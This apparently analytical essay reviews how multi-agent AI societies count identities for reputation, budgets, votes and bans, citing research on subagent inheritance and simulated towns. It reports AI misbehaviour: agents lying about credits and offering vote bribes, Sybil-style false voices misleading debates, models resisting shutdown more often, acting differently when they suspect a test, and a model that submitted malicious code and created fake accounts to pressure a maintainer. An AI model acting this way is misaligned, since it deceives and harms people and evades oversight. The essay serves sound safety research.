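Current systems let subagents inherit a lot from their parent agents, often for convenience. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) classifies subagents by whether they receive all of the parent's memory, a selected part or none, and by whether they persist or exist for only one task. In the paper's tests of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, a subagent created to hold a continuing conversation received its parent's full working state, including the chat history. It could also fall back on the parent's login credentials, and it had most of the parent's tools by default. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, offered only subagents for specific tasks.

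The child's memory is a snapshot of the parent's, so if a user corrects the parent afterward, the child may keep following the old instruction. This makes blame harder to assign, because the parent may have dropped that instruction before the child acted. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of corrections that a child must check before it relies on an inherited memory. They would also give a child only the memories and tools its role requires, and prevent parents from granting permissions they do not have.

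Letting subagents inherit a reputation can multiply it. Suppose an agent has earned a score of +10 from ten honest deals and starts five subagents. If each subagent inherits the score, the group has six identities with +10 each, or 60 points from ten deals. It also gains the same advantage in ties as Kerr and Cohen's sellers with several accounts.

If children inherit nothing, an agent can delegate its misconduct to a child, for example by telling it to take payment for goods and never deliver them. The child receives a bad rating and disappears, and the parent keeps the money and its score of +10. A rule that passes on good records but not debts has both problems.

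Holding the parent responsible for everything its children do prevents this, but it can discourage useful delegation. Suppose a subagent can do a task worth 1 unit to its parent, with a 1% chance of a mistake that harms somebody else by 10 units. The expected harm is only 0.1 units, so the task is worth doing. If the parent has to compensate the victim, it still expects to gain 0.9 units. But if the mistake leads to a ban that makes the parent lose 200 units, the expected loss is 2 units and the parent will not delegate. Full responsibility therefore deters much less useful work when the penalty is close to the harm. Deliberate fraud may need a larger penalty, because the society will not catch every case.

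A reasonable compromise is to keep one reputation for an agent and all its copies and subagents. A copy or subagent can show that a reputable parent stands behind it, but it has no score of its own to add to the parent's, and praise and complaints about any of them go into the same record. This works well for subagents, but it becomes unfair to a copy that has been diverging for months, because the copy would suffer for misconduct it had no part in. A society that uses this rule therefore also needs a way for copies to become independent.

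A copy should need more than a new name to count as a separate agent. Zhu and Wang allow a descendant of a revoked agent to continue only if an authority independent of the old lineage issues it a new grant. A society could apply the same principle to reputation and votes by requiring a copy to have its own accountable party and accept its share of any existing debts before starting a new record.

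*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes giving a derived agent its own identity, cryptographic keys and memory space, and letting it inherit only approved components, such as tested skills. It could also combine components from two or more parents. That makes lineage harder to use as a basis for rules, because it would be unclear which parent's reputation, debts and vote the derived agent should share.

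### Splitting a fixed quota

Resources are easier to divide than reputation, because a society can check that the parts do not add up to more than the whole. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent with a spending limit of 100 units produces two successors. If each receives the full limit, they can spend 200 between them. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, forking "creates principals, not authority". If the original has already spent 30 units, its successors can receive at most 70 in total, and the original loses its authority when they start.

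When the parent keeps running, as it usually does with subagents, its own spending has to count as well. If a parent has a budget *B* and spends *c* itself, the budgets of its children must satisfy

*c* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

Each child applies the same rule to its own children. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total spending then stays within the first agent's budget, however many times its descendants retry a task. The proof assumes that the software enforces each limit and counts retries against the same pool.

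Ye and Tan found no violations when they tested a similar rule. Such limits are useful even when nobody is cheating. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

The budget must also be impossible to copy. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a system that represents a budget as an object in the programming language. The language prevents a program from duplicating this object or using it again after passing it to another agent. If the budget were an ordinary number, a parent agent could pass it to a child and keep using it.

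The Sybil problem can recur inside a lineage if its quota is divided equally among its members. Suppose that two sibling agents share a lineage's 5 units, 2.5 each, and one of them starts three subagents. If the society then divides the 5 units equally among all five members, that sibling and its subagents get 4 units and the other sibling gets 1. Each agent should instead be able to divide only its own part, so that the sibling and its subagents share 2.5 units.

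A vote is harder to split usefully. If an original and its copy each have half a vote and disagree, their votes cancel out. If they must cast one whole vote, the society has to decide which of them controls it. A parent should plainly control the vote it shares with a short-lived subagent, but after an original and its copy have diverged for months, neither has an obviously better claim.

Bans also need to cover an agent's descendants. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervisor should also shut down its subagents, with time limits to stop any that remain. *L3M* similarly retires an agent's descendants along with it, starting with the most distant. This is sensible for subagents doing the parent's work, but too broad for a copy that separated from its parent long before the offence.

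### Choosing a count for each rule

*The Artificial Self* cautions that human concepts such as "agent" and "identity" often fit AI systems badly and need careful translation. A society may not have to settle what an agent is, because it can count agents differently for different rules, depending on what each rule is meant to protect.

If a vote is meant to give every owner an equal say, the society should count accountable parties rather than agents. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses a proposal of this kind, in which citizens have AI agents that could vote for them and each agent answers to its own human. Giving such an agent more votes because it had copied itself would give its owner more than an equal say. If a simulation instead treats the agents themselves as citizens, a copy with a long history of its own has a reasonable claim to a vote. The society would then have to limit copying,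 or require the parent to give up part of its vote, to prevent agents from creating a majority by copying themselves.

If a resource rule is meant to protect a common pool, a single quota for each lineage (an agent together with its copies and subagents) stops agents from taking more by multiplying. If the rule is meant to give every running program enough memory to function, the society has to count instances, and it should limit how many an agent can start. Payment is better based on contribution, provided the society can verify the work.

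*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that a sanction on an AI agent works only if it reaches all the entities that share the agent's goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Anna always gets the blame when Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are content whenever either succeeds, punishing only one leaves the other free to pursue their shared aim. The law should therefore treat them as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second.

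A common origin is not enough to justify punishing copies together. The justification depends on whether the copies are still working for the same ends, which is difficult to observe. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that they were the only copy and would never run again. They take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is suggestive, but the message also made the shutdown sound permanent, which could explain the increase by itself.

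The proposed solution does not require outsiders to identify shared goals. AI agents would act through an "A-corp", a legal entity with publicly recorded human owners, its own property and a digital certificate that authorises its actions. The A-corp would pay for harm done in its name, however many agents were involved. Its managing agents would have a reason to share control only with agents they trusted, because a bad choice could lose them the resources they all needed.

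A-corps are a promising way to assign blame and debts, though the argument that they would develop coherent goals is still theoretical. They would not settle who gets a vote, because one owner might set up several A-corps. A society that wanted one vote per owner would still have to count the owners.

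## Whether language-model agents exploit identity rules by themselves

Identity rules make newcomers pay dues, take some privacy from owners, and cause majorities to lose votes they should have won. If designers knew that agents never take a second name unless told to, they could leave most of these rules out of a closed simulation. The rules would matter mainly on open networks, where people with their own aims run the agents. But if agents find the exploits on their own, even a small simulation where nobody intends harm needs protection.

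Most studies cannot show whether language-model agents would exploit identity rules by themselves, because the researchers supplied the idea. Kerr and Cohen scripted their dishonest sellers, and SWARM's agents also followed fixed scripts. Other researchers use language models as attackers but tell them what to do in the prompt. A scripted attack can show how much an exploit earns, and a prompted one can show how easily other agents fall for it. To learn whether agents would think of an exploit themselves, researchers have to leave it out of the prompt but give the agents the means to carry it out.

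### False voices in group discussions

Groups of language-model agents often discuss a question before answering it, which is meant to help them catch one another's mistakes. A party that controls several members can use the discussion to mislead the group.

Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, tested groups of four agents, built on a mix of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and moonshot-v1-32k, that debated each question over three rounds. The researchers took over one agent and had it argue for a wrong answer while also speaking for two agents that did not exist. By their count, the three honest agents then faced three opponents instead of one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 26.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 86.7% to 46.7% on questions about logical fallacies. The debates also became much longer, with more than three times as much text on two of the arithmetic sets.

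In a group of six, a single compromised agent still did substantial damage. A group running only an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, lost less accuracy, dropping from 94% to 78%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the invented agents, because the attack also used other forms of persuasion. The accuracy figures for the mixed groups are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each set may have had as few as 15 questions.

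*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what extra identities add, because it varied the number of attackers. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, each speaking once a round. The researchers instructed none, one or three of them to keep asserting the same plausible but false answer. After every round, they privately asked each honest agent for its answer. They used 143 questions and six models: Hy3-preview, Qwen3.5-Flash, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B.

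Without an attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. One attacker using one identity is not a Sybil attack, so the extra identities added about 16 percentage points. A strict rule of one identity per party would have left about three-quarters of the damage. The extra identities also provided more turns to speak. One attacker who spoke three times a round might have done just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

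The presence of other honest agents protected an agent only slightly. A single honest agent facing one attacker ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for honest agents in a group of ten on the same questions. Agents that had adopted the false answer seem to have helped the attacker persuade the rest. In a given round, an agent had a 9% chance of adopting the false answer if no other honest agent held it, and a 66% chance if at least five did. Part of that difference may come from questions on which every agent was easy to persuade.

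An operator who read only the discussion transcripts would badly underestimate the damage. With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Choosing a model that answers more questions correctly on its own would not necessarily help. On one set of questions, Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% correctly before the attack. Under attack by three agents, Hy3-preview abandoned 25% of its correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80%.

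Both experiments show that language-model agents are poor at resisting false identities. In both, however, the attackers were carrying out the researchers' plan.

### Which actions three open-ended societies allowed

Other researchers have given agents general goals and let the agents decide how to pursue them. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues ran ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days (*Emergence World*, 2026). *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026) describes a smaller reconstruction of that town in which the researchers enforced the rules. Rehm built GovSim-SelfGovern, where five agents share a fishery and write their own laws (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, 2026).

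| Society | Extra identities | Copies | Return after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World | A new agent, if 70% of agents approved | Allowed by the constitution, but with no listed tool for it | No route described |
| *Guardrails Between Agents* | No tool described | No tool described | No route described |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | No such action described | No such action described | Impossible after starvation; Rehm studied exile, not return |

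None of these societies let an agent register a second name, copy itself or come back on its own authority, so the absence of Sybil attacks and whitewashing from their results is not evidence that the agents would have refrained from them.

### A new agent by vote

Emergence World let agents create other agents, and Akkil and colleagues recorded how often they did so. They ran one town on each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini) and a fifth on a mixture of all four. Agents could talk, trade, steal, set fire to buildings and vote on proposals. All the agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, none survived in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, and three survived in the mixed town.

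An agent that wanted to add a member to a full town needed the votes of six others. If the proposal passed, an administrative program that took no other part in the town would create the new agent. No town gained a member. No agent in the Claude town proposed adding one, though such a proposal would probably have passed, since 98% of all votes across the town's 58 proposals were in favour.

The agents in the mixed town came closest to exploiting identity rules. The survivors approved a new member called Lux, adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux arguing that a fourth member would make the group better able to withstand a faulty one. The proposal was marked as implemented in the town's records, but Lux never appeared or cast a vote. Akkil and colleagues count one agent's later talk of Lux as misinformation about an agent that did not exist, though the agent may have been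 sincere, given the town's records.

The lack of new agents is weak evidence of restraint, because the voting rule made adding agents a poor way to cheat. The other agents had to consent openly to a newcomer, which would have had its own memory and could have voted against its sponsor. To control 70% of the votes alone, an agent would have needed 20 loyal newcomers, giving it 21 of 30 votes.

The town's constitution also contained a rule against whitewashing. Agents could "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves", but they remained responsible for what they had done under earlier versions and names, which in effect made a whole lineage accountable. The rule was never really tested, because the 60 most frequently used tools include none for forking or renaming. Agents could write new tools if a vote and a code review approved them, but the five towns produced only two, both minor.

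### Punishing agents that cannot change their names

*Guardrails Between Agents* ran its version of the town 79 times, with ten agents on a single Grok model and two or three simulated days per run. Every agent kept one identity, which gave punishment its best chance of working.

Punishment failed to deter the worst offender. In one comparison, agents could report a crime from anywhere in town. When proof depended on witnesses, 21 of 50 reports led to punishment, and the agents committed 154 crimes over five runs. When a signed record of every action supplied the proof, 36 of 39 reports led to punishment, and the agents committed 118 crimes. Across both conditions, one agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The typical gap between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive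 conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning.

An agent like this has little reason to whitewash, because a bad record does not bother it. The other nine might have had more reason to change names. In an earlier comparison, also over five runs per condition, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when witnesses could prove a crime, and 9 when the signed record could prove it. The counts are small, but they suggest that these agents responded to the threat of punishment. If agents can rename themselves in a later experiment, researchers should watch the ones that punishment deters at least as closely as the habitual offender.

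The researchers also divided the agents among three organisations and scripted one organisation to cheat while it ran the town's central record. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, and punished innocent agents based on 55 false reports. The victims kept complaining, but nobody proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, though the victims could have. This counts slightly against the idea that agents quickly find strategic uses for rules, although they had only two simulated days.

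### Laws that expel members

In GovSim-SelfGovern, each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round for up to 12 rounds. In the harshest setting, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, enough for four agents. Agents propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote. The laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move money or expel members. Rehm tested eight models.

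When fish were plentiful, making laws raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest setting, the share was 2.5% with laws. The agents often proposed expulsions but seldom passed them. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals across all settings, and 1.6% of those laws passed.

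Rehm then changed how voters saw one expulsion law without changing its effect. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 54.7% when the removal would happen in a later round and no name appeared. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of their written explanations mentioned the removal.

This society would also give agents a strong motive to acquire extra names. If a law divided the 28 units equally, each of the five agents would get 5.6 units, less than the seven it needs. If one agent could register a sixth name that needed no fish of its own, it would receive two shares of 4.67 units, or 9.3 in total, and survive. The other four would fall even further short of seven. But the agents had no way to register such a name, so the experiment cannot show whether hunger would have led them to do it.

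### Cheating that nobody requested

Agents in Emergence World did cheat in other ways without being told to. Akkil and colleagues found 18 messages in which agents in the Claude town asked neighbours for credits, falsely claiming to have run out when the ledger showed they still had some. The rules forbade deception, and the town recorded no thefts, assaults or arson. There were fewer than 18 separate incidents, because a lie told to five neighbours counted as five messages.

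Agents also tried to buy extra votes, making about 25 offers in the Grok town. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could verify only two completed deals, and in one of those the recipient returned the payment. An agent willing to invent a shortage or pay for a vote has an obvious use for a second identity, but these agents had no easy way to carry out a Sybil attack.

The most direct evidence comes from outside the simulations. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute. The institute had relaxed some safeguards for the test but had not sanctioned this behaviour, and it says that no harm resulted. *Guardrails Between Agents* credits a human maintainer's refusal with exposing the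 conduct.

The fake accounts amounted to a Sybil attack. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because the model's answers often described such an attack as harmful when the institute asked about it separately. In replays, specifying that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often the model attacked.

This was one incident in a hacking test on the open internet, so we cannot infer from it how often an ordinary agent in a simulated society would do the same. But it shows that at least one model has created false identities that its testers had not asked for. A designer who gives capable agents free registration should expect that they may use it this way.

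### Prompts, suspicion and reruns

Even an experiment that gave agents the means to create identities would be hard to interpret, because small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In Rehm's voting test, agents in the harshest setting approved their own removal 34% of the time with no extra guidance in the prompt. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Describing second identities as enterprising, or as fraud, might shift the results just as much.

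The explanation for crime in Emergence World is also disputed. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers think the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits. This explanation doesn't fit the Grok town well, because fighting began there within hours and the first theft followed within 90 minutes. In the reconstructed town, an agent whose profile called for conflict committed most of the crime.

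The profile does not fully explain the offences either. In the original mixed town, Anchor had the same role but ran on Gemini, and it committed only 3 of the 237 offences, while two other Gemini agents committed 216. Conduct depended on the combination of model, instructions and circumstances, so a test of one combination may not predict conduct under another.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Emergence World's prompt told each agent that it was an AI living in "an agent civilization". Some models that know the setting is artificial may treat crime as part of a game, and the researchers who reconstructed the town therefore declined to count it as a failure of the model. Others may become more careful. In replays of the July incident, newer Claude models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for the original model. They also said more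 often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when they don't suspect a test.

Findings about simulated agent societies may also be due to chance. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* that most published findings about such societies come from a single run. They ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, and 32 of the 37 measures they tracked were stable. Some pairs of agents formed lasting partnerships in several runs, more often than chance would explain.

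That result did not hold when Alisch and colleagues changed the model or the set of personalities, so repeating a run can show that a finding is not due to chance, but not that it applies to other agents. Rare or explosive behaviour may also vary more between runs than the measures they tracked. In the reconstructed town, five runs under identical rules produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes.

A single run can show that an identity exploit is possible, but not that agents will avoid it. Suppose a researcher offers free registration and no agent registers a second name in five independent runs. If agents exploited the rule in 45% of runs, five runs without an exploit would still occur about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the researcher would need 59 runs without an exploit, and the result would apply only to that model with those instructions.
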